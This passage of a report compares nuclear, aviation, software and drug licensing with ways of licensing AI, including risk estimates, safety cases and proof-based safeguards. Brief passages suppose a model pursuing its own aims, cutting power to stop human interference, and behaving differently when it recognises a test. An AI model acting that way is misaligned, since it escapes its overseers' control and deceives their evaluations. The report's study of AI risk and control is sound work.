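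Manufacturers claim that their newer designs are far safer. Westinghouse calculated a core damage frequency of about one in 2 million years for its AP1000 reactor. Raju argues that the accident record rules out figures this low with very high confidence, even if safety has improved steadily over time. The record certainly shows that core damage was far more frequent in past reactors. It is weaker evidence about the AP1000, because none of those accidents involved one, but the design is also too new for Westinghouse to support its figure with a long operating record.

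### Why airliners are different

The service record of airliners suggests that engineers can predict very low failure rates. US regulators require some aircraft systems to run for an average of more than a billion hours between failures. Testing one system for that long would take 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and calculate the benefit of backups, much as reactor analysts do.

John Downer, of the University of Bristol, doubts that the calculations deserve the credit. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that even elaborate tests are open to dispute. The Federal Aviation Administration has engines tested by firing freshly killed birds into them while they run, and experts still argue about what kind of bird to use, how many and at what speed. He argues that regulators really rely on the record of earlier aircraft that were almost the same.

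This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly, so a lesson from one aircraft remains useful for the next. They waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and new composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners. They also learn from crashes. After two Comet airliners crashed in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress was cracking the metal at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed. Airliners now have rounded windows.

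Concorde departed from the standard airliner design and had a much shorter record. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash. Downer puts that rate at roughly ten times worse than that of ordinary airliners, though one crash is weak evidence for a rate. Even with no crashes, 50,000 flights would have been far too few to show that Concorde was as safe as ordinary airliners.

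Only about 400 reactors existed in 2011, of several types and generations, and builders adapt each one to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, many nuclear experts said that those designs showed little about the safety of other plants. Downer replies that, if so, one plant's accident-free years show just as little about another's safety. It is hard to see how the industry can accept the experts' argument and reject Downer's.

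His argument is strongest for whole plants and rare combinations of failures. It matters less for pumps and diesel generators, which have long records of their own.

### What the estimates are good for

Risk analysts accept part of this criticism. In its guide to common questions about risk assessment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that past accident rates would predict future ones only if plants were alike and stayed the same, but plants differ and change over time. It says that assessments are meant to find ways accidents could happen, show which are more likely, and identify improvements, and that they do not predict the future.

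An analyst can correctly rank a reactor's possible accidents by likelihood even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. If all the estimated frequencies are ten times too low, the most likely accident still ranks first, and the owner still knows what to fix first. The ranking fails if the analyst leaves out a major cause or badly misjudges one, as happened with the tsunami at Fukushima.

The best evidence for the analysts is what Rasmussen's team got right before Three Mile Island, but the improvements since then also support them. From 1988 the NRC had owners examine their own plants for weaknesses, and many later requests to change a licence describe improvements that came from risk assessments. Visualizing Energy reports that the core damage frequency of US reactors fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005. These frequencies are calculated, so the fall cannot independently confirm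 the method. Some of the improvement also came from better training and control rooms, which were a response to an accident rather than to risk assessment.

The defence also has a limit, because the NRC does use the totals. When an owner asks to change a licence, the agency may compare the plant's average core damage frequency with a numerical guideline. In an example from the agency's own guide, the analyst is 90 per cent sure that the frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and the average is about 27 in a million. An official who sees only the average may not realise that the frequency could be nearly four times as high, or higher.

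According to Behr, Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chairman, said in 2021 that rules for advanced reactors should use risk estimates but must rely on defence in depth where data is missing. This approach is sensible, but it requires officials to recognise when data is missing.

### How much came before licensing

When the AEC began licensing commercial reactors, engineers understood much of the physics and had results from government test reactors and many small experiments. But they had no usable estimate of how often accidents would happen, and little evidence of how emergency cooling would work in the much larger plants that utilities were about to order.

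Most of what is known about how reactors fail was learned after licensing began. Years of operation supplied the failure rates of pumps, valves and diesels. Research paid for by the regulator revealed problems with emergency cooling and produced the first full risk calculation. Accidents forced the NRC to take fires, small leaks and operator mistakes more seriously and, in 2011, to re-examine floods and earthquakes. Licensing therefore began without a full model of how reactors fail. Today it rests on a good understanding of how components fail, but a much weaker understanding of how whole plants fail.

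The AEC could start licensing reactors without accident statistics because most layers of defence in depth do not depend on them. Licensing also gave it the authority to demand more evidence, but it did not always use that authority well. The Idaho test reactor fell behind schedule while the money went to breeder reactors, and nobody assembled the warnings from other plants before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Anyone who expects licensing to produce the missing knowledge about AI would have to fund the research and make someone responsible for reading incident reports.

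## How reactor licensing treats software

A new computer program has no failure record like the ones engineers keep for pumps and diesel generators. Around 1975, engineers in the United States, France and Canada began designing computers to shut reactors down in an emergency. Regulators then had to decide how far to trust a safety system that had no failure model.

### Faults that do not wear in or out

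Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that because software does not wear out, every fault in it is there from the start. Each is a mistake somebody made in specifying, designing or writing the program.

A program that fails on a particular input will normally fail every time that input recurs, until someone fixes it. Its failures can still be described by a rate, because nobody knows when the input will next occur. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, stresses that this rate depends on the setting in which the program is used. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

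Engineers who are unsure of a steel beam can make it thicker than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that programmers have no equivalent, because software does not fail from exceeding some measurable stress limit. For example, a program that works when the temperature is 99 or 101 degrees may fail at 100.

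Many faults also show up extremely rarely. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running.

### Why a second copy does not help

Two identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so they give the same wrong answer to the same input. A tenth of the diesel generator failures in the earlier example had a shared cause, but for design faults in identical software the share is close to 100 per cent. If such faults make a program fail on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs it to act), two copies will fail together on about 1 in 1,000, not the 1 in a million expected if their failures were independent. The second copy helps only with other kinds of failure, such as a processor burning out.

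Designers can instead ask separate teams to write different programs for the same job. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program, which they ran on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs are harder than others and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

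Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. That is ten times better than one program alone, but a hundred times worse than the 1 in a million that independence would give.

Butler and Finelli calculated how much the assumption of independent failures matters, using three programs that vote once a second and are each wrong once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing cannot show whether the assumption holds, because if two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for a century and probably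 never see it.

### A billion hours

Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini note.

By the rule of three, a tester who wants 95% confidence in that rate needs

n = 3 ÷ (1/1,000,000,000) = 3 billion hours

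without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years, provided that nobody changed the program in the meantime.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another route. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion of a program, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for at least another t hours is

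t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before it had even odds of lasting another billion.

Correcting faults as they appear improves a program, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing time increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood argues that the cautious course is to treat the corrected program as new and start counting again.

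Reactor protection is an easier case than flight control because emergencies are rare and a simulator can run through them quickly. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could establish very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If a program handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing might be enough. They doubted that many real systems could be tested this quickly, since someone also has to check every answer. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. The doubt was now whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could recognise a wrong answer.

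### Evidence other than testing

A developer's record is one possible supplement. If a company's last ten programs all met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own. That is respectable for most purposes but far too weak to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. The formula also assumes that the eleventh program is similar to the other ten, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

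Mathematical proof can cover every input, which testing cannot, but it still depends on its assumptions. A proof that the computer will shut down a reactor at 330 degrees does not protect the reactor if the engineers should have specified 320. Proofs can also contain errors. By 2011 the proof tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

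Combining test results, a good track record and proofs justifies more confidence than any one of them alone. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought the gain would still fall far short of what the most demanding systems needed. They later said they had not set a fixed numerical limit for all software, because what can be shown depends on the program and the evidence.

Aviation regulators kept their one-in-a-billion target but judged software by how carefully the developer wrote and checked it. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice cannot show that a program meets such a target. They preferred to design the plant so that it did not need software that reliable.

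### Sizewell B

Britain took roughly that course with Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that has generated electricity since February 1995, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025). Its protection system monitors signals such as coolant temperature. If a signal crosses a set limit, the system drops the control rods and starts the emergency pumps.

The target for the whole protection system was no more than one failure in 10 million demands. In *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, Welbourne, who worked for a firm that reviewed the plant's computers, explains how such a target is derived. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year. If the regulator tolerates a radioactive release only once in a million years, the protection system can fail on only about 1 in 10 million of those occasions.

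Nobody could justify that figure for a single system of any kind. Welbourne puts the practical limit at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, because people make mistakes in design, manufacture and operation that affect all of a system's channels. For safety-critical software, British guidelines allowed no claim better than 1 in 10,000. The requirement for Sizewell B's computer was only 1 in 1,000.

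The plant therefore has two protection systems. The computer-based primary system deals with all the faults in the design. Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, has a minister explaining that a non-computerised secondary system would cover "the less unlikely faults". If the two fail independently, a secondary system that fails once in 10,000 demands brings the total to

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

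Rare faults require less protection beyond the computer. If a fault happens on average once in 10,000 years and the computer misses 1 in 1,000 such faults, the plant will face that fault without protection on average once in 10 million years.

The computer still had to satisfy the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator at the time. The Inspectorate demanded excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. Reviewers examined the documents and code, and traced the requirements through to the finished program. They also had to show that the code in the machine matched the code the programmers had written. One of their tools, MALPAS, can help prove that code does what its specification requires. In 2020 Atkins, an engineering firm, chose MALPAS to check the protection software for Hinkley Point C, according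 to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020).

*Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that in January 1993 a British Computer Society task force told the inspectorate it was "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The task force suggested upgrading the secondary system. A manager at Nuclear Electric, the plant's owner, replied that the safety case did not require the software to work perfectly. His reply was reasonable, because the target for the computer already allowed for some failures. But his argument relied on the secondary system as a backup, which was a reason to take the task force's suggestion seriously.

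By the rule of three, about 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Littlewood mentions extensive statistical testing of the Sizewell B software, but it took place after licensing, so the inspectorate licensed the computer before it had the most direct evidence for that rate.

Canada's Darlington plant relied on two different computer systems, each with a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Late in the project, Canadian regulators decided they wanted much more evidence. The plant's engineers had to rewrite the requirements in formal logic and analyse the code, and they also ran about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. Those runs alone support a failure rate no better than 3 in 10,000.

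An official British study group that reported after Sizewell B opened was wary of relying on two computers. It found that regulators could confirm only modest levels of software reliability. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge, Bloomfield et al., 1998), called claims of extreme reliability "not believable" if they assumed that different programs failed independently. The group still thought computers could make plants safer, and it noted that their record so far was good.

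### The British limit today

The cap has hardly changed in three decades. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives 1 in 10,000 as the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, though it allows that better techniques might change this. Without a strong justification, the claim should be no better than about 3 in 10. Evidence for a better figure has to cover both how the developer produced the system and what independent checkers found in it. If the checkers find many faults, that also casts doubt on the developer's methods.

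If the most important safety functions need two different systems and one uses a computer, ONR expects the other to work without a computer. It applied the same thinking to the new Rolls-Royce small reactor design, where it welcomed a hardwired backup. Designers would like more freedom, and a British government research programme has funded work on whether a reactor could rely only on programmable protection systems, according to the University of Bristol's *Reliability Limits of Programmable Protection Systems*.

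### The NRC and AI in reactors

American regulators put less weight than British ones on a reliability figure for each system. Bishop, who has worked on research for both countries' regulators, describes the NRC's approach as deterministic and based on compliance, and the British one as more probabilistic (*Nuclear regulations in transition*, 2025). Identical software poses the same danger in both countries. American engineers have used at least two different systems against each event that could start an accident, in line with the NRC's general rule on diversity.

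The NRC's thinking on AI seems to be changing. According to an opinion article by Stephen Saunders for Fierce Network, the agency used to consider its existing rules generally sufficient because they do not depend on a particular technology. It now funds research into how to verify AI systems and where its regulations have gaps. Saunders takes this as an implicit admission that AI fails differently from ordinary software, though an agency might also fund such research to find out whether it does.

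The NRC's strategic plan for AI classifies uses by how much they automate. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, called the plan the most significant guidance they knew of, but found that nuclear regulators had taken few concrete steps. Classifying uses this way is sensible because an engineer can reject a maintenance schedule suggested by a model, but nobody may have time to overrule a model that controls the emergency pumps. A system that keeps learning after approval is even harder to assess, because the test results come from an earlier version. The FDA faces a similar difficulty with updates to approved medical software.

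### What a general-purpose model permits

A regulator could limit how much credit it gives an AI model's safeguards without knowing how the model fails. But the limit would mean less than it does for a reactor. Sizewell B's engineers could list the emergencies that the computer had to handle, whereas attackers search for weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards.

ONR also tells its inspectors to be wary of combining small reliability claims for several weak computer systems. For a set of low-integrity systems in a reactor, it would normally accept a combined claim of only about 1 failure in 10 demands. Ten AI filters that each miss half of all dangerous requests would together miss about 1 in 1,000, provided they fail independently. AI developers who put several similar filters around a model should expect the same scepticism about such a figure.

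Some uses of AI allow a different kind of backup. A bank's payment system, for example, can refuse every transfer above a fixed limit, whatever an AI agent requests. But no simple device can detect whether a page of chemistry would help a poisoner, the way a thermometer can show that a reactor is too hot. A second AI model could check the page, but if it was trained on similar data, it might miss the same cases as the first, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

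Keeping the software's task simple is the hardest measure to apply to AI, because people want a general-purpose model for tasks that its developer did not plan. A regulator could still require simple controls around the model, such as a small program that decides which files and machines the model can reach. Engineers could test that program thoroughly and perhaps prove some of its properties. The controls would make the model less useful, and they would not restrict a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

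## Whether the chance of an AI catastrophe can be calculated

A reactor analyst calculates the chance of a meltdown from the ways a plant can fail, how often each failure occurs, and how the failures combine. A core also holds a known amount of radioactive material, which puts a physical limit on the harm.

Whether the chance of an AI catastrophe can be calculated depends on how the catastrophe would happen. An AI agent that helps run the grid might black out a large city by accident, after misreading a sensor. A criminal might cause the same blackout by using a model to attack the grid. Or a model might pursue an aim its developer never gave it, and cut the power to stop people from interfering. An analyst would need different evidence to calculate the chance of each.

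| What the analyst needs | Accident | Deliberate misuse | A model pursuing its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of failures | Long, and grows with every new use | Partly known from past crimes | Mostly conjecture |
| A rate for each | Countable for common uses | Depends on who tries, and how hard | No catastrophe to count |
| How failures combine | Copies of a model share its faults | The attacker picks the combination | The model may pick the combination |
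| A limit on the harm | Whatever the system controls | The target and the attacker's means | Unknown if the model can gain access or copy itself |

Accidents are the AI risk most like the reactor case. A bank that uses an AI agent to answer customers can count its mistakes per 10,000 requests, and a cap on payments would limit the damage.

The risk of misuse is harder to calculate because attackers adapt, which is also why the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals. But insurers can calculate the risk of some deliberate acts, such as burglary, because thousands of burglaries happen every year. The greater obstacle with catastrophic misuse is that it is rare, so almost all the statistics come from smaller crimes.

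An analyst has very little evidence for estimating the risk from a model with aims of its own. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that a loss of human control over AI is unprecedented by definition. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the analyst's job to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs. An event tree might omit a path that the system finds after the tree is drawn.

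### Bands instead of failure rates

Wisakanto and colleagues say that an engineer can divide a power network into parts with known failure rates, but that nobody can yet do this with a neural network, despite much research on how neural networks work internally. They adapted the reactor method so that it doesn't need failure rates for parts.

Their assessor starts with the AI system's features: what it can do, what it knows about risky subjects, and which tools and connections it has. She also considers the areas of society where harm could occur. She takes one feature at a time, imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, holds everything else fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. If the feature is knowledge of computer security, for example, she might ask how much the system would need to know to break into a hospital's network without expert help. She then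 traces the steps from the system to the people it would hurt.

The method covers harm from incompetence, such as a wrong diagnosis, and harm from competence, where a system does something dangerous very well. Developers can already catch many kinds of incompetence by measuring accuracy and robustness. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, which are harder to foresee because nothing has malfunctioned.

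The assessor gives each harm a likelihood and a severity, but only in broad bands, such as a factor of ten. Say she puts the yearly chance of a certain attack between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the deaths it would cause between 10,000 and 100,000. The expected number of deaths a year then lies between

1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1

and

1/1,000 × 100,000 = 100

If the true likelihood and severity are each one band higher, the answer rises to between 100 and 10,000. A workbook combines the results for all the harms into a report card, in which a harm that nobody thought of counts as zero.

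Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". That is reasonable for deciding what to investigate next but a weak basis for a licence, because a band chosen without data is still an opinion. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study used failure records for pumps and valves, and reviewers still found that it had greatly understated its margins of error. The AI method's main advantage is that the assessor has to write down her evidence and assumptions, so an official can see which entries are guesses.

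### Following a ransomware estimate

In 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, produced actual figures for AI-assisted cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. The one they describe most fully involves gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through unpatched software, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Before adding AI, the researchers estimated the yearly damage as

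gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

With their best estimates, that gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The researchers relied partly on judgement to estimate the number of gangs. Many criminals rent their ransomware from a supplier for a share of the ransom. The researchers assumed 150 such customers for each of the three biggest suppliers and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in all. They assumed about 200 of these were ten-person gangs. They then kept the 40 per cent that attack companies of the right size, the 40 per cent of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29 per cent of those that get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine, which they rounded to ten. The share that both steal and encrypt data is particularly uncertain. One of their sources found data theft in 96 per cent of ransomware cases, while another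 found it in 30 per cent of attacks that involved encryption.

No source gave the number of attempts, because gangs do not publish their failures. The researchers estimated it in three ways:

- A gang's working time would allow about 300 attacks a year. They thought that sounded too many for ten people to manage, and halved it to 150.
- Court cases and other records suggested three or four successes per person each year. With a success rate of about 10 per cent and ten people, that means 350 attempts.
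- A gang that wanted one ransom a month to keep up morale would need 400.

They picked 200, giving the most weight to working time. Choosing 400 would have doubled the final answer to about $205 million. The estimates of 350 and 400 also assume a 10 per cent success rate, although the researchers later settled on 6.4 per cent. With the lower rate, the estimate from court records would be nearly 550 attempts.

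The researchers calculated the 6.4 per cent by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, much as a reactor analyst follows a path through an event tree. For instance, they gave a gang a 70 per cent chance of gaining administrator rights and a 65 per cent chance of then spreading through the company's network. They based these figures on surveys of company security and their own judgement, and an outside expert reviewed the model. They calculated the damage by adding an average recovery cost of $650,000 to an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that only 30 per cent of victims pay.

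Ransomware is common enough to allow a rough check of the result. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the gangs in the model, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year. A company that traces cryptocurrency payments put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The check is not fully independent because it uses the same guess of 700 customers, but nobody could run even this check on an estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

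### Adding AI to the estimate

The researchers next asked security experts how each input would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve certain tasks from two hacking tests, Cybench (40 competition puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. These nine gave estimates, discussed them, and then revised them.

Nobody has data linking a score on either test to the number of gangs or the size of a ransom, so the link is entirely a matter of opinion. Some of the tests are also a poor match for the skill in question. For example, neither test measures skill at negotiating a ransom, so the researchers used Cybench as a stand-in, partly because its code-breaking puzzles might indicate how well a gang could encrypt its victim's files.

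The human experts worked on only the small-company ransomware attack. For all nine attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer as five imaginary experts. With the AI of October 2025, the model's answers put the yearly damage from the ransomware attack between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range, with 90 per cent confidence. The human experts expected a much larger increase from AI than the model did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

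In two of the other attacks, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI would reduce the damage. One reason was that they expected the tools of the time to hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which had the statistical side effect of excluding some of the worst outcomes.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assumed that criminals could use the AI without restrictions, and did not model how defenders would respond. They hope that publishing detailed figures will let experts find exactly where they disagree. The ransomware estimate allows this, since anyone who objects to the figure of 200 attempts can replace it and see how the estimate changes.

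The same approach would be much weaker for a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues say that an entirely new kind of AI attack would need a different method, and that people struggle to estimate rare, extreme losses intuitively. The NRC also asks experts for estimates when it lacks data, but its experts can draw on decades of reactor operation and experiments.

### Numerical limits on risk

A risk estimate is useful for licensing only when someone has set a limit to compare it with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the British nuclear limits as an example. The regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

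AI companies mostly use thresholds based on capability rather than risk. A company might promise stronger security, for example, once a model can help a beginner write working malware. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that companies defined unacceptable models by their abilities and did not seem to set limits on risk itself. Testers can check an ability directly, which is a large practical advantage. But Murray and colleagues object that a company cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce risk, or whether they are sufficient, if it never measures risk.

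A company could choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which AI abilities would push the risk above that level, and then test only for those abilities. This makes day-to-day decisions easier, but the company still has to rely on an uncertain risk calculation to identify the abilities.

The ransomware estimate shows why a legal limit on damage would have to specify how confident the regulator must be that the damage stays below it. If a law barred any model that raised the yearly damage from ransomware attacks above $500 million, a developer could cite the most likely figure in the simulated experts' answers, about $103 million, while an opponent could cite the top of the range, $1.75 billion. A requirement of 95 per cent confidence would block the model.

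Many developers prefer to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers use different baselines. If the baseline is the models already available, small increases can add up. Five releases that each raise the risk by 10 per cent raise it by 61 per cent in total, although every developer can truthfully say its own model added little.

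Choosing a limit is a political decision, and politicians could make it before anyone knows how to measure the risk. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the need to define harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps. American regulators went in the opposite order, with the NRC adopting its safety goals in 1986, eleven years after the first full calculation of reactor risk.

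### Proof instead of probability

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that provable guarantees about advanced AI would be the most dependable. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to get such guarantees, which they called guaranteed-safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification in the world the model describes.

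For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would contain equations for how electricity flows and how demand varies. The specification might require that the AI make a blackout no more likely than if it did nothing. The verifier would let the AI take control only with a proof that the AI meets this requirement. The regulator would not need a record of the AI's past failures, because the proof would cover everything the AI could do within the model. The regulator would still need evidence that the equations describe the real grid.

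Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but a general-purpose chatbot affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers, and nobody has equations that predict what those people will do. Nobody has written a mathematical definition of "helps a terrorist" either. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore suits a machine with a defined job much better than the models that most licensing bills cover.

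Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has backed this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. It used nuclear power as one benchmark for the guarantees it wanted. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's proofs.

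In November 2025 the programme dropped plans to invest in specialised AI systems that would use its tools, because general models were improving quickly, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026 by the programme's director, Nora Ammann, reports that £18 million went to building better proof tools instead. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

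Its tools would rely on some proofs being far easier to check than to find, just as a sudoku is easier to check than to solve. An AI model could search for a proof and a small program that people trust could check it, so a regulator would not have to trust the AI. But Ammann notes that people would then have to examine the specification and its assumptions very carefully, because the checker would not catch mistakes in them.

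### What people can prove about software today

Proofs about ordinary software have largely become easy to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer.

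The results are strong but narrow. For example, one proof shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once.

The proof is possible because a memory error has an exact definition. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work is deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard that is, but their reasoning is sound.

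These proofs are about programs that Claude examined and don't show how Claude itself will behave. They could still make a licensing system safer. Developers could use the same methods on the simple programs that limit a model's access. Better-protected software would also have fewer flaws for an attacker to exploit, whichever AI model they used.

### Safety cases

A safety case lets a developer argue that a model is safe enough without calculating one overall figure for the risk. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. For example, the main claim might be that releasing a model would not significantly help anyone make a nerve agent. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the ability to help, perhaps with a trial in which chemists who used the model did no better than chemists who used a search engine.

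If the model does have the ability, the developer needs a different argument. It could try to show that filters block dangerous answers, that staff detect and ban people who keep trying, and that thieves cannot steal the model. If the danger is that the model pursues its own aims, the developer could argue that its controls would stop the model or that the model is trustworthy. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described these kinds of arguments in 2024. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but developers lose it as their models improve.

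A safety case may still contain numbers. The one for the Sizewell B reactor relied on its computer missing no more than 1 emergency in 1,000. But a chain of plausible claims can also be less convincing than it looks. If a case depends on five independent claims, and a regulator is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If one of the claims is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. Similarly, Wisakanto and colleagues find that developers often fail to record the assumptions on which the results of their AI safety assessments depend, although one false assumption may invalidate the whole assessment.

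Safety cases make it easier for a regulator to refuse a licence for good reasons than to grant one with confidence. She can reject a bad case with fairly little knowledge of how AI fails, for example by noticing that the chemists in a trial were students or that nobody tested the filters in Russian. To accept a good one, she must judge whether the developer has considered every important way the claim could be false. That requires a reliable list of possible failures, which is also the first thing a reactor analyst needs.

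### Whether regulation would produce the knowledge

Opponents of licensing can argue that it is premature, because a regulator without a model of how AI systems fail would have to guess. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised the project, to argue that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, missing knowledge about AI is a reason to start regulating.

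The history only partly supports the reply. Carpenter and Ezell write that the FDA's standards developed together with pharmacology and the science of experiments. Cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much to shape the agency's idea of testing drugs in phases. The FDA could demand good trials partly because scientists outside the agency were working out how to run them. Drug harms are also relatively easy to learn from because many occur in enough patients to be counted.

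AI accidents and everyday misuse have some of these advantages. Murray and colleagues had to guess how often gangs attack because criminals conceal their failures and many victims conceal their losses. A regulator could require developers to report how often people try to misuse their models and how often the safeguards stop them. Within a few years, analysts could use these counts in place of some of the opinions in such estimates. The counts would not include misuse of models that people download and run on their own computers.

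The reply is weaker for catastrophes. A drug company learns about a drug's dangers by first giving it to a small number of people, but nobody can run a small trial of losing control over an AI system and be sure that it stays small. Reactor engineers largely avoided a similar problem by testing parts separately, which AI researchers cannot yet do with a neural network. A regulator could make companies fund research into how to do this, but could not dictate when the research would succeed.

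AI Now thinks the FDA's approach works best for particular uses of AI, where a company can test whether a product is safe and effective. For the general-purpose models underlying those uses, it says identifying every possible harm in advance may not be feasible, and it suggests that regulators look instead at how financial supervisors handle risks to the whole banking system.

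## How a drug is tested in phases

To assess a new drug's risks, regulators let the company give it to a few people, then to more, and count what happens to them. They seldom calculate the risks from knowledge of how the body works. Suppose a company has a new pill to prevent migraine, which patients would take every day for years. It would follow the usual route.

### The first human dose

The company first tests the pill in animals, normally a rodent and a larger species, to find the highest dose that does no harm. Suppose that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats, the more sensitive species. Small animals generally clear drugs faster for their weight, so researchers divide the rat dose by about 6 to get a human equivalent, here about 8 milligrams per kilogram. They then usually divide by 10 for safety, so a 60-kilogram volunteer would start with about 48 milligrams.

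Regulators are trying to rely less on animal testing. In 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal-testing requirements for some therapies, including monoclonal antibodies (BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*). In June 2026 the agency proposed guidance on using computer models of the body to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect (RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*).

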